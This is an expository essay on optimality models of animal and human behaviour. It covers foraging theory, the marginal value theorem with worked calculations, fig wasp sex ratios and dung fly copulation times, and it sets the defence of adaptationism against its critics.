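# Optimal-agent models and observed behaviour: how much they explain and why they fall short

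## How a model of optimal behaviour is built and tested

An optimality model predicts behaviour by finding the option that maximises a stated payoff under stated constraints. Ecologists use such models to predict what animals eat and how long they search in one place, economists to predict what people buy, and cognitive scientists to predict how people judge and perceive. In each field, the modeller then compares the prediction with what the subject does.

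Some of the simplest and most heavily tested optimality models come from the study of foraging, the search for food. *Optimal foraging*, by Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov, traces the mathematical models of foraging to two 1966 papers, one by Emlen and one by MacArthur and Pianka. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, calls the phrase "optimal foraging" unfortunate because readers take it for a claim about the single best way to forage. An optimality model identifies only the best of the options the modeller listed, given the limits the modeller assumed.

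### The parts of the model

Stephens sorts the assumptions of any model of optimal behaviour into three groups: a decision (what the animal controls), a currency (what it maximises, here called the payoff) and constraints (what limits it). The predicted best choice is calculated from these assumptions.

The prey model, one of the two basic foraging models, consists of a choice, a payoff and a set of constraints. A predator meets food items one at a time and either attacks each item or keeps searching. The choice is how often to attack each type of prey. The payoff is net energy per unit of time, averaged over the long run. The constraints are that the predator cannot search while handling a catch, that it meets prey at random, that each type has a fixed energy content, handling time and encounter rate, and that the predator knows these values and recognises each type on sight.

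Suppose a large beetle holds 10 units of energy and takes 2 minutes to handle, and a predator meets one for every 10 minutes of searching. A predator that eats only beetles gains 10 units every 12 minutes, or 0.83 a minute. A small ant that holds 2 units and takes 4 minutes to handle yields only 0.5 units per minute of handling, so the predator should ignore it. If beetles become half as common, the beetle-only diet yields 10 units every 22 minutes, or 0.45 a minute, and the predator should eat ants too. One of the model's less obvious predictions is that whether a food belongs in the diet depends on how common the better foods are, not on how common it is itself.

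### Fitness, utility and reward

Biologists usually take the payoff to be fitness, an organism's expected contribution of genes to later generations. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, define an optimal strategy as one that maximises fitness, and they compare individual actions by reproductive value, roughly the future reproduction an animal can expect from its present state. Hardly anyone can measure the fitness effect of a single act directly, because fitness depends on a lifetime or more of events and ten minutes of feeding changes it too little to detect. Modellers therefore use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the payoff. According to Pyke and colleagues, foraging models all assume that fitness depends on how efficiently an animal feeds, usually measured in energy. The proxy can diverge from the payoff, for instance when a bird close to starving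 does better to gamble on a variable food source than to take a steady one with the same average.

In economics the payoff is utility, a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Utility can't be measured directly, so economists either use money in its place or infer it from choices the person has already made. A utility function fitted to a set of choices will match those choices, so it has to be tested on new ones.

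Artificial agents have a reward function, a rule that scores their behaviour. During training, engineers can read the score exactly, which biologists cannot do with fitness. But the score is often a proxy for something harder to write down, as when points in a game stand in for playing well. A researcher who models an animal or a person as a reward maximiser has to guess the function, as the economist does.

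### A worked example: the marginal value theorem

The other basic foraging model concerns when a forager should leave a patch of food, such as a berry bush or a flower with nectar. A patch yields less and less as the forager empties it. Eric Charnov published the standard solution, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. Biologists have since applied it well beyond feeding. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues, 2013) lists uses that include how long males should copulate and when a virus should burst the bacterium it has infected.

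Let a patch yield this much food after t minutes:

g(t) = 100t / (t + 10)

The first 10 minutes bring 50 units, the next 10 bring only about 17 more, and no stay however long brings 100. All patches are alike, and travel from one to the next takes T minutes. A full cycle of travelling and feeding lasts T + t minutes and yields g(t), so the long-run rate of intake is

R(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

A forager that leaves very early spends most of its time travelling. One that leaves very late spends most of its time in a nearly empty patch. Somewhere between, R reaches a peak, and at the peak its slope is zero. The slope, by the quotient rule, is

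R′(t) = [g′(t)(T + t) − g(t)] / (T + t)²

which is zero when

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

The left side is the rate at which food is coming in at that moment, called the "marginal" rate, and the right side is the average rate over the whole cycle. The forager should therefore leave when its intake rate in the patch has fallen to the average for the habitat. Staying raises the average as long as the next minute brings in more food than an average minute, and lowers it after that.

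For this patch the marginal rate is g′(t) = 1000 / (t + 10)². Putting both expressions into the condition gives

1000 / (t + 10)² = 100t / [(t + 10)(T + t)]

and clearing the fractions leaves 10(T + t) = t(t + 10). The term 10t appears on both sides and cancels, so t² = 10T, and the best stay is

t = √(10T)

With 10 minutes of travel, the forager should stay 10 minutes. It then gains 50 units in a 20-minute cycle, or 2.5 a minute, and its marginal rate of gain when it leaves is 1000/400, also 2.5. If travel takes four times as long, 40 minutes, it should stay twice as long, 20 minutes.

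| Stay (minutes) | Food from the patch | Food per minute, travel 10 | Food per minute, travel 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.3 | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 50.0 | **2.50** | 1.00 |
| 20 | 66.7 | 2.22 | **1.11** |
| 40 | 80.0 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

The peak is rather flat, so a large departure from optimal behaviour can have little effect on the payoff. With 10 minutes of travel, a forager that stays for half or twice the optimal time loses only 11 per cent of its intake, and one that misses the optimal time by two minutes loses about 1 per cent.

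The best stay also does not depend on the number 100. If every patch in the habitat were twice as rich, the best stay would not change, because the average rate would rise along with the marginal rate. Yet, as Calcagno and colleagues point out, researchers commonly test the prediction that foragers should stay longer as patches improve, and attribute it to the theorem. Their analysis of habitats with identical patches shows that an improvement can lengthen the stay only if it steepens the gain curve enough. In a mixed habitat, however, a forager should stay longer in a richer patch of this kind. If a forager in the ten-minute-travel habitat came upon one rare patch of double richness, the habitat average would remain near 2.5, and the intake rate in the rich patch would not fall that low for about 18 minutes. The common prediction is therefore right for differences between patches within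 a habitat like this one but wrong for differences between two such habitats, and a researcher who confuses the two will test the theorem against something it does not imply.

The best stay also depends on what the forager maximises, which so far has been gross intake. If it maximises net intake instead, and each minute of travel uses one more unit of energy than a minute of searching, the best stay with 10 minutes of travel rises from 10 minutes to 12.2. The textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging* presents Cowie's 1977 experiment on great tits as a similar case, in which the prediction from gross energy was too short and accounting for the energy used in travel and search brought it much closer to the birds' behaviour.

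The theorem is an as-if model. It predicts only that a bird will behave as if it were maximising, and doesn't require the bird to do calculus. Stephens separates the theorem's condition, which any best stay must satisfy, from a rule the animal might follow, such as "measure the current rate and leave when it equals the average". A forager that always left after 10 minutes would meet the condition in the first habitat but break it in the second.

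### Direction, value and variation

A model like this can pass or fail in three separate ways, and much of the argument over optimality comes from confusing them. The distinctions here follow *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994), a paper on what it takes to show that a trait is optimal.

**Direction.** In practically every case studied, according to Stephens, animals stay longer when travel takes longer. He thought this was perhaps the most general empirical trend to come out of two decades of modelling in behavioural and evolutionary ecology. But the test is lenient. He also reports McNamara's argument that any rate-maximising model would predict the trend, and he grants that many looser models, in which animals merely prefer more food in less time, would fit it too. Predicting the right direction therefore supports all of these models, and is only weak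 evidence for the specific prediction of the square root of 10T.

A test of **value** checks whether foragers stay for the predicted times, such as 10 minutes in one habitat and 20 in the other. It needs an accurate gain curve and a standard, fixed in advance, for what counts as a miss. Orzack and Sober cite two conflicting readings of the sex-ratio data that Werren published in 1980. Thornhill and Alcock wrote that the predictions "are met with incredible precision", while Leigh saw "a great deal of scatter". One standard Orzack and Sober suggest is whether the 95 per cent confidence interval around the observed average includes the predicted number. But a small study can make a model look better than it is, because its wide interval will include almost any prediction. Models have a much poorer record on value than on direction. Stephens and John Krebs found 11 unambiguous quantitative fits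 in 125 studies of the patch and prey models, though about 64 per cent of those studies had not set out to test a number.

**Variation.** This test is whether the model accounts for differences between individuals, and between one occasion and the next. Suppose a model predicts a stay of 10 minutes and the average stay is exactly that, but half the animals always leave at 5 minutes and the other half at 15. The model passes the test of value even though no animal behaves as predicted. Orzack and Sober therefore ask for repeated measurements of each individual. Their example is a digger wasp whose females either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. The population may show the mix of digging and entering that a model predicts either because every female mixes the two in that proportion or because some females only dig and others only enter. In the second case, selection may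 explain the population's mix but not why a given female digs. Orzack and Sober could find only two sets of studies in evolutionary biology, including the wasp work, with the data needed to distinguish these cases.

Many optimality models are poorly suited to this test because they predict no variation. The prey model implies that a predator should always take a given type of prey or never take it. Observers have consistently found partial preferences instead, and Stephens notes that the all-or-nothing prediction disappears as soon as a modeller lets choices vary even slightly. The patch model could predict variation, because animals differ in hunger, energy reserves and exposure to predators, and a modeller could work out the best length of stay for each animal on each occasion. In practice, Nonacs (2001) writes in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, researchers have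 applied the theorem only to the average animal in the average state of its environment. An average cannot show whether the remaining differences are noise or a sign that the model is missing something.

### Explained variance and meta-analysis

Explained variance, written R² or r², quantifies the result of the test of variation. It is the share of the variance in a set of observations that a model or factor accounts for. Variance is the average squared distance of the observations from their mean, so it measures how widely they spread.

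Four observations can show how R² is calculated. Two foragers with 10 minutes of travel stay 6 and 14 minutes, and two with 40 minutes of travel stay 16 and 24. The mean stay is 15 minutes, and the squared differences from it add up to 164. The theorem predicts stays of 10, 10, 20 and 20 minutes, so each observed stay differs from its prediction by 4 minutes, and the squared differences add up to 64. The model therefore accounts for 100 of the 164, which gives an R² of 0.61, or 61 per cent.

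If every forager stayed 5 minutes longer, the spread would still be 164, but the squared misses would also total 164, and R² measured against the model's own predictions would fall to zero. The squared correlation between predicted and observed stay lengths, which is what r² usually denotes, would remain at 0.61, because a constant error doesn't affect a correlation. The two figures often go by the same name, although only the first reflects a consistent miss.

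The figure also depends on what the researcher chose to vary. If all the foragers had faced 10 minutes of travel, the theorem would have predicted the same value for all of them and explained none of the spread, even if it got the average exactly right.

A meta-analysis statistically pools results from many studies. The analyst converts each result to a common scale, often a correlation, gives more weight to the more precise studies, and computes an overall average and a measure of how much the studies disagree. The tally of 11 fits in 125 is only a count, which gives a large, careful experiment the same weight as a small, rough one. A pooled average is more informative than a count, but it describes only the kind of study that went into it, and the best-known low figures for explained variance come from ecology and evolution at large, not from tests of optimality models.

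There are four competing views of the gap between model and behaviour. Defenders of optimality models hold that the approach is sound and that a wrong prediction suggests a wrong payoff or a missing constraint. Critics hold that the models have failed, or that researchers adjust them so freely that no result could count against them. A third camp keeps the idea of maximising but applies it to agents with limited time, knowledge and computation. A fourth holds that much of the unexplained variation is noise that no model could predict. The camps disagree partly about measurement, namely what the figures for explained variance refer to and how much better any model could do. They also disagree about whether the errors are random or mostly in one direction, and whether the fault lies in the payoff or in the assumption that the agent is maximising anything.

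## The case for optimality models

Defenders of optimality models claim that researchers learn something specific by working out the best behaviour and comparing it with what animals do. They do not claim that animals are perfect. John Maynard Smith, one of the biologists who brought game theory into the study of evolution, set out this position in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). He argued that testing a model tests the modeller's hypotheses about the payoff, the constraints and the way the trait is inherited, rather than the general proposition that nature optimises. In *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990), he and Geoff Parker argued that the models serve to improve biologists' understanding of particular adaptations, not to demonstrate that selection produces optimal ones.

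West, Dall and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century*, defend the same position for today's behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction. They assume that animals maximise fitness only as a starting point, because the assumption gives unambiguous predictions. Limits of physiology or information will keep animals from the maximum, but a researcher who has calculated it can measure how far short an animal falls and look for the limit responsible.

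One of their examples is the male redback spider, which somersaults into the female's jaws while mating and often dies there. Two benefits could explain this. The meal might nourish the eggs he fertilises, or it might keep the female occupied, so that mating lasts longer and she is less likely to mate again. Researchers tested both and rejected the first. A male that survives is unlikely to find another female anyway, so he gives up little by dying. The researchers were asking which benefit outweighs the cost, not whether spiders are optimal.

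Behavioural ecologists also leave out most of the genetics and physiology behind a behaviour, a bet they call the "phenotypic gambit". West and colleagues justify it by its results. For instance, the same explanation of cooperation applies to viruses, bacteria, insects and birds, even though the mechanisms behind their cooperation have almost nothing in common.

### How researchers use a failed prediction

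West and colleagues' fullest example comes from ants. In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. If the queen has mated only once, a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers. Theorists in the 1970s predicted that the queen should then favour equal investment in sons and daughters, while her workers should favour investing three times as much in females as in males. Across many ant species, investment leaned towards three to one, as predicted if workers control it. It was roughly equal in solitary species and in social species with ordinary genetics, where the three-to-one prediction doesn't apply.

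However, the model failed badly within species. Some colonies raised almost nothing but males and others almost nothing but females, which nobody had predicted. Theorists then revisited the assumption that queens mate only once. When a queen mates with several males, her workers are less closely related to their sisters, and where both kinds of colony exist, each should specialise in one sex. Colonies of the wood ant *Formica truncorum* did raise mostly females when the queen had mated once and mostly males when she had mated several times.

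Workers could use smell to judge whether their queen had mated more than once. Ants have a coat of hydrocarbons that gives them a smell, and workers respond to how much that smell varies within the colony. When a queen's two mates happen to smell alike, her workers produce the sex ratio that would suit a single mating, so the model also accounts for their mistakes.

Each revision was more than a patch, because it made a new claim about which colonies would raise which sex and which workers would get it wrong, and that claim could have proved false. But West and colleagues offer the story as an illustration of how the field made its greatest advances, and one success can't show how often a revised model fails its next test.

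### The as-if argument in economics

Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* defended optimality models in economics. Critics had complained that real firms don't calculate the way the theory of the firm assumes. Friedman replied that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by how realistic its assumptions are.

Friedman's example is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the equations for the paths of the balls, judges every angle exactly and does the sums instantly. Nobody believes the player does any of this. The predictions work because a player must somehow arrive at much the same shots to be an expert. Friedman thought that competition similarly drives out firms that fall far short of the largest possible profit, so the survivors behave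 as if they had maximised it.

The as-if argument depends on a filter that works only on situations that have come up. Suppose someone tilts the table slightly. With the slope added, the equations still give the right shot, but the player learned on level tables and will miss until he has practised on this one. An economist who had tested the as-if model only on level tables, with excellent results, would have had no warning of this. Good predictions in one domain therefore do not justify predictions in another. To judge whether they will carry over, the economist needs to know how the player chooses his shots, which the as-if argument was supposed to make unnecessary. This matters most for policy, where economists want to predict the response to a tax or a rule that nobody has tried.

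The as-if argument also needs a strong filter. Bad players don't become experts and bad firms may go bankrupt, but shoppers who choose badly keep shopping. Natural selection is a much better candidate because it has had a very long time to work on behaviour that directly affects reproduction, so the argument should be most likely to hold there.

### Local mate competition

Wasp sex ratios are the defenders' strongest case. The choice is unusually simple, since each egg becomes either a son or a daughter, and *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* attributes the field's success partly to this simplicity. The fitness consequences are also fairly easy to work out, which is why Shuker, Pen and colleagues (2005), in *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition*, think one can expect even a quantitative fit here.

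W. D. Hamilton published the theory of local mate competition in 1967. It applies to species in which one or a few mothers lay their eggs in the same small place, such as a fig or the pupa of a fly. The sons mate where they hatch, and the daughters then leave. If only one mother lays in a fig, her sons compete only with each other to mate with their sisters. If a few sons can fertilise all the sisters, a further son adds no grandchildren. A daughter in his place would add some and would also give his brothers another mate. When several mothers share the fig, sons can also mate with other mothers' daughters, so an extra son can give his mother more grandchildren.

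Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each, and a mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of matings her sons win. If both lay 50 sons, each scores 50 plus 50, or 100. If one of them switches to 25 sons, she has 75 daughters, and her sons are a third of the males competing for 125 females, so they win about 42 matings. She scores 117. Once both lay 25 sons, each scores 150. A mother who then switched alone to 50 sons would score 133, and one who switched alone to 10 would score 137. A share of 25 per cent sons is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone.

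For n mothers with equal numbers of eggs, let x be one mother's share of sons and s the share that all the others lay. Her success per egg is

W = (1 − x) + x · [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)] / [x + (n − 1)s]

The first term counts her daughters. The second multiplies her sons by the number of females per male in the whole patch. At the equilibrium the slope of W with respect to x is zero when x equals s. That condition reduces to (1 − s)/s = (n + 1)/(n − 1), and so

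s = (n − 1) / 2n

The formula needs a correction for the wasps' genetics. When brothers and sisters mate, as they often do in a fig, mothers become more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons, who come from unfertilised eggs. This raises the value of daughters relative to sons. In *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) therefore multiply the share of sons by (1 + F)/(1 + 2F), where F measures inbreeding and is zero in a population that mates at random.

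| Mothers in the patch | Share of sons, (n − 1)/2n | Corrected, with F = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 32% |
| Very many | 50% | 43% |

Hamilton took the zero for a single mother to mean just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. A fig wasp also needs sons to chew the hole through which her daughters leave.

### How closely wasps match the prediction

Optimality models have an excellent record of predicting the direction of effects. Greeff and Kjellberg compiled 36 data sets on 25 species of fig wasp. Broods contained far more daughters than sons, and the share of sons fell in only 2 of 33 data sets when a second mother arrived, and in only 1 of 25 when a third did.

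The theory has also predicted effects nobody had looked for. Shuker and colleagues considered a female of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* that arrives at two fly pupae after another female has laid in one of them. The first female's sons will emerge early and stay to mate with females that emerge later, so competition among males will differ between the two pupae. The model predicted that the second female would lay a larger share of sons on the fresh pupa if the other already held eggs, and a larger share on the used pupa if she also laid on the fresh one. Females shifted their sex ratios in both predicted directions. Earlier versions of the theory gave no reason to expect one mother to lay different sex ratios on pupae a few millimetres apart.

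Allen Herre's work on fig wasps in the 1980s bears on Friedman's filter. He compared species that differ in how often several mothers share a fig, and found that wasps came closer to the optimal sex ratio in the situations their species met most often. This is the pattern to expect if selection shaped the behaviour. However, *Testing models of facultative sex ratio adjustment in the pollinating fig wasp* (Greeff and Newman, 2010) points out that later genetic work found some of Herre's species to be sets of near-identical ones. Some of his figs with two mothers may therefore have held mothers of two different species, whose sons were not competing with each other.

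The formula predicts the proportion of sons less well than the direction in which it changes. On average across species, broods from two mothers had 1.5 percentage points fewer sons than predicted, and broods from three mothers 4.3 points fewer. Of the 20 species with data on three mothers, 17 fell below the prediction. Single mothers laid about 12 per cent sons, which is more than the only model that gives a figure for them allows. Greeff and Kjellberg conclude that no species fits both the predictions and the assumptions of the standard formula, although twenty years earlier West and Herre had expected future work to consist mostly of "dotting i's and crossing t's".

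Greeff and Kjellberg review eleven possible explanations for the failed prediction and dismiss only four. Mothers may enter a fig one after another instead of together, or lay very unequal numbers of eggs, and in both cases the best share of sons is lower. Researchers also count adult wasps, whereas the theory predicts the sex ratio among eggs. Often more than 10 per cent of the young die before adulthood, and in one species 23 per cent of male larvae died, against less than 7 per cent of females. Defenders of optimality models expect failed predictions to prompt this kind of search for explanations, but nobody has yet shown which explanation is right for most of the species.

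### A simple rule that imitates the optimum

Researchers killed fig wasp mothers at different times after they had entered a fig and found that the wasps lay most of their sons first and most of their daughters afterwards. That habit alone can produce much of the predicted pattern, without the mothers counting anything. Suppose a mother carries 50 eggs and lays 8 sons, then 42 daughters. Alone, she produces 16 per cent sons. If two such mothers share a fig with room for 60 eggs, each runs out of room after laying 8 sons and 22 daughters, and the share of sons rises to 27 per cent.

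From experiments in southern China, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* that sons increase because mothers get in each other's way, with no adjustment to mate competition. This cannot fully explain the behaviour of all fig wasps. In 13 species, mothers who shared a fig with one other mother each laid more sons than mothers on their own, which could not happen if they were only cutting short a fixed laying sequence. The evidence is cleaner for two of these species. Experimenters gave a mother companions who could not reproduce, by cutting off the companions' egg-laying organs in one case and irradiating them in the other, and she laid more sons although nobody else's offspring were in the fig.

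The rule makes these wasps much like the billiard player. In ordinary figs, laying sons first comes close to the optimum. When experimenters crowd a fig with far more mothers than it would naturally hold, the broods become mostly male, although the formula never predicts more than half males. Greeff and Kjellberg argue that this is not a failure of selection, because selection can't have shaped the response to a situation that never arises. They are right about selection, but the formula still fails as a predictor outside the conditions in which biologists had confirmed it.

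Shuker and West (2004), in *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, examined a related limit in *Nasonia* by asking what a female detects when she adjusts her sex ratio to the presence of other females. As West and colleagues describe the result, she responds to the eggs that others have laid rather than to the females themselves. She will therefore misjudge how many females are present whenever the others have yet to lay or are laying slowly. Shuker and West suggest that this may explain some of the variation in the species' sex ratios. Researchers using a model that assumes perfect information could not explain that variation, and might even count it as evidence against optimality.

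### What the misses cost

Most fig wasp studies pool the offspring of all the mothers in a fig, so they measure the group's sex ratio rather than each mother's. Greeff and Newman put two *Platyscapa awekei* females on each fig, 10 to 20 minutes apart, and waited for the offspring to mature. They then genotyped 2,489 offspring from 28 figs to identify each one's mother.

When two mothers sharing a fig have clutches of different sizes, the theory makes the more specific prediction that they should lay the same number of sons. At this population's level of inbreeding (F = 0.36), a mother with 30 offspring should lay about 30 per cent sons and a mother with 60 about 15 per cent, or about nine sons each. Greeff and Newman compared this model with one in which a mother responds only to the size of her own clutch. The data were 36 times more likely under the model in which she responds to both clutch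 sizes.

The correlation between predicted and observed sex ratios was only 0.397, equivalent to an r² of about 16 per cent. Steven Orzack had suggested a correlation of around 0.95 as the standard for accepting that a trait is optimal, and by that standard the model fails. But Greeff and Newman then simulated wasps that followed the model perfectly, except that chance settled the sex of each egg, with the predicted odds. The average correlation in the simulated data was 0.387. **A completely correct model would have scored no better than the real one did.**

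This doesn't fully vindicate the model. The real mothers laid on average 1.3 fewer sons than predicted, and a correlation doesn't measure a consistent shortfall. An F of 0.625 would have fitted the data best, well above the measured 0.36, and a researcher free to choose F afterwards could have removed much of the discrepancy. The simulated ceiling also assumes that each egg's sex is determined independently, like a coin toss. A wasp that lays sons first and then daughters has a more regular sex ratio, and a correct model of her behaviour could score above the ceiling.

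Greeff and Newman also calculated how much fitness each mother lost compared with the best she could have done, given what the other mother in her fig had laid. Biologists call this proportional loss the selection coefficient. The median was 0.010, a loss of 1 per cent, and the mean was 0.021. The simulated wasps lost 0.012 on average, so chance alone could account for more than half of the mean loss. The calculation uses the model's fitness equation, as Greeff and Newman acknowledge, so the estimate also misses any effect on fitness that the model leaves out.

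A fitness disadvantage of 1 per cent is tiny beside the benefit of favouring daughters at all. By Greeff and Kjellberg's calculation, a lone mother who lays 10 per cent sons in a population where everyone else lays half sons gains 80 per cent in fitness. In populations as large as those of fig wasps, natural selection could in principle remove a strategy with a disadvantage of even 0.01 per cent. But that would take a stable environment, and here the best number of sons shifts with every change in the other mother's clutch. In one of their examples, the best number is 45 sons out of 210 eggs, and any number from 42 to 48 lowers fitness by at most about 0.1 per cent. If the other mother lays 10 per cent more sons and 10 per cent fewer eggs in all, the best number becomes 44. Selection therefore acts strongly on the large bias towards daughters and weakly on small differences in the number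 of sons, which is roughly the pattern of fits and misses in the data.

### One dung fly, two verdicts

Different researchers can count the same result as a success or a failure. West and colleagues cite biologists' ability to explain why male dung flies copulate for 36 minutes as one of the field's quantitative successes. Nonacs's survey of tests of the marginal value theorem lists the same species as stopping 14 per cent too early. Both assessments trace back to research that Parker published in 1970.

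A male yellow dung fly displaces the sperm that earlier males have left in a female. The longer he stays with her, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but the gains diminish and he loses time he could spend looking for another female. He faces the same problem as a forager deciding when to leave a patch of food. To measure the gains, Parker irradiated some males with cobalt-60. Their sperm still fertilised eggs, but those eggs didn't hatch, so he could tell which male had fertilised which eggs. The last male to mate fertilised over 80 per cent of the eggs still to be laid.

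Parker calculated the best length of copulation from the gain curve and the time males spend searching. *Thirty Years of the Biology of Spermatozoa* gives the result as 42 minutes and calls it close to what he observed in the field. Parker is more modest in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications*, where he describes the observed duration as "in the general area predicted". He observed 36 minutes, which is 14 per cent less than 42 and consistent with both descriptions.

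The disagreement is smaller still when measured by payoff. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, give the share of eggs a male fertilises in t minutes as 1 − e^(−ct), where c is the rate at which he transfers sperm, and put ct at about 2.2 for small and large males alike. If an average male reaches 2.2 in 36 minutes, c is about 0.061 per minute. His best stay is then 42 minutes if he needs about 155 minutes to find his next mate. With those figures, a male who leaves after 36 minutes gets more than 99 per cent of the best possible rate of fertilisation. This reconstruction is rough, but the payoff curve would need a far sharper peak for a six-minute error to matter much.

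Parker's model also rules out staying until nearly all the eggs are fertilised, and flies don't stay that long. On the same curve, a male would need 75 minutes to fertilise 99 per cent of the eggs and would lose about 8 per cent of his rate by doing so. Charnov and Parker's result also covers variation between individuals, which most tests of optimality ignore. Larger males transfer sperm faster and copulate for less time.

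The model predicts that copulation lasts 42 minutes, but the observed time is 36, so the claim that "we can explain why it lasts 36 minutes" is too strong. Counting the species simply as a miss is also too harsh, unless one had decided beforehand that a 14 per cent difference was too large. Both judgements ignore possible error in the prediction itself, which depends on field estimates of searching time and sperm displacement.

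### Is biology game theory's best application?

West and colleagues write that this work "has provided the most successful application of game theory" in any natural or social science, and give three reasons. First, biologists know that their players maximise fitness, while economists have to guess at preferences. Whether fitness is as well known a payoff as this suggests is disputed. Second, biologists have moved on from stock games such as the prisoner's dilemma to models built around the biology of particular species. Third, they can run experiments on other species, and comparisons across many species, that nobody could run on people.

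These are good reasons to expect optimality models to succeed, but they don't measure how well the models do. For that, West and colleagues offer five examples: pied wagtails sharing winter territories, the great tit's clutch of 8 or 9 eggs, the dung fly, the split sex ratios of ants, and the changing proportion of females in a sex-changing shrimp. Only some of these are clearly games, in which a player's best choice depends on what the others choose. A biologist can work out the best clutch size for a pair of great tits without considering what other pairs do. The dung fly is a mixed case, because Parker notes that a male's fitness depends on other males' strategies, but the prediction of 42 minutes treats their effect as fixed. The ants and the shrimp are real games, because the value of a son depends on how many sons others produce.

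Local mate competition is as pure a case of game theory as biology has, and researchers have tested the theory on dozens of species. Its record of predicting the direction of effects correctly, across species that have been evolving apart for tens of millions of years, is hard to match. Its predictions of exact values are off by a small amount, mostly in the same direction, as Greeff and Kjellberg describe.

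The claim that biology is game theory's best application also needs a comparison with other fields, which West and colleagues do not make. The obvious comparison is with experiments on how people play games, where game theory's record is mixed. Economists would probably point instead to the auctions in which governments have sold radio spectrum since the 1990s, under rules that game theorists helped to write. Those auctions are a success of design, though, and it is unclear how to compare them with accurate predictions of wasp behaviour. Ranking the fields would require a common measure, such as how much better game-theoretic predictions do than a simple guess across a sample of studies not selected for their results. Without one, West and colleagues can fairly claim only that biology is among game theory's best applications.

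## The case that optimality models fail or cannot be tested

When the sex-ratio model failed within ant species, theorists kept the assumption that workers maximise fitness and changed the assumption about how often queens mate. Defenders of optimality models count this as progress. Critics object that if researchers always respond to failure this way, no observation could show that a trait is not an adaptation.

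The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known version of this objection in a 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that any dome built on arches leaves between them. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might suppose the architect wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists make the same mistake when they divide an animal into traits and propose a use for each. If one proposed use turns out to be wrong, they said, biologists propose another without questioning the assumption that some adaptive explanation must be true. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, they warn against confusing the use of a structure with "the primary evolutionary reason for its existence".

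The encyclopedia gives Donald Symons's 1979 account of the female orgasm as an example of a by-product explanation. The tissue responsible develops in all embryos before the sexes diverge, and selection acts strongly on the male orgasm because males who never have one don't reproduce. If Symons is right, the female orgasm didn't need a benefit of its own to evolve. A biologist who compared only the possible benefits would miss this explanation.

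Orzack and Sober reply that the same charge applies to pluralism, Gould and Lewontin's view that several causes besides selection have shaped most traits. By-product stories are as easy to invent as adaptive ones, and a pluralist whose story fails can always tell another. The reply is fair, but it shows only that both sides have the problem. To solve it, researchers have to name the rival explanations and look for evidence that separates them, but the encyclopedia notes that biologists still publish claims of optimality without specifying any alternative.

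Maynard Smith defended the models by arguing that they do not test optimality itself. In doing so, he conceded part of the criticism, because successful predictions cannot support the claim that animals are optimal if failed ones cannot count against it.

### Pierce and Ollason's eight reasons

Pierce and Ollason (1987) made the most sweeping attack in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*. They listed their objections in decreasing order of importance and argued each one on the assumption that readers had rejected those before it. This let them claim, without contradiction, both that the models cannot be tested and that tests have refuted them. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987) replied in the same issue of *Oikos* with *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*. They accepted some of the criticisms near the end of the list and rejected the rest as misreadings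 of optimality theory and of scientific method.

A foraging model treats feeding as a separate activity whose reward an animal can maximise, but a bird that keeps watch for hawks eats more slowly. Pierce and Ollason argue that either feeding is not a separate activity, in which case there is no reason to expect the bird to maximise its intake, or the real activity is "feeding while avoiding predators". They see no way to identify the real activities except by looking for something that animals maximise, which is circular. That leaves only reproductive output, and saying that selection favours the animals with the most offspring explains nothing.

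Stearns and Schmid-Hempel answer that fitness has a precise meaning within any given model. In population genetics, for instance, it is the number that best predicts how gene frequencies will change. They add that the deepest axioms of every science are circular and that scientists justify them by their usefulness. This deals with the complaint about the word "fitness", but a precise definition doesn't tell a biologist how much food a bird should give up for safety from a hawk, and someone has to measure that.

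**Learning.** The marginal value theorem assumes that a forager knows its habitat. Pierce and Ollason cite two mathematical studies of how an animal might learn the best time to leave a patch. In both, behaviour would take infinitely long to reach the optimum. However, a forager may still get close to the optimum quickly, and being close is nearly as good because the payoff curve is rather flat there.

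A biologist can always find some function for which an observed behaviour is optimal, and describe the environment so that the behaviour fits. Pierce and Ollason conclude that tests of a behaviour's function are circular. They would be right if biologists could learn a model's inputs only from the behaviour it is meant to predict. But Parker measured the dung fly's gain curve in separate experiments with irradiated males. He could have drawn the same curve whether males in the field copulated for 10 minutes or 80, so his prediction of 42 minutes could have been badly wrong. Similarly, before observing what a bird eats, an experimenter can test whether it can tell two sizes of prey apart.

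Pierce and Ollason's most persuasive criticisms are about how researchers had tested the models. Some had tested models that assume random search on animals that search systematically. Others had tested predictions that rival models also make. Many had looked for agreement with a model, which is easier to find in small, noisy samples because they often fail to reveal discrepancies.

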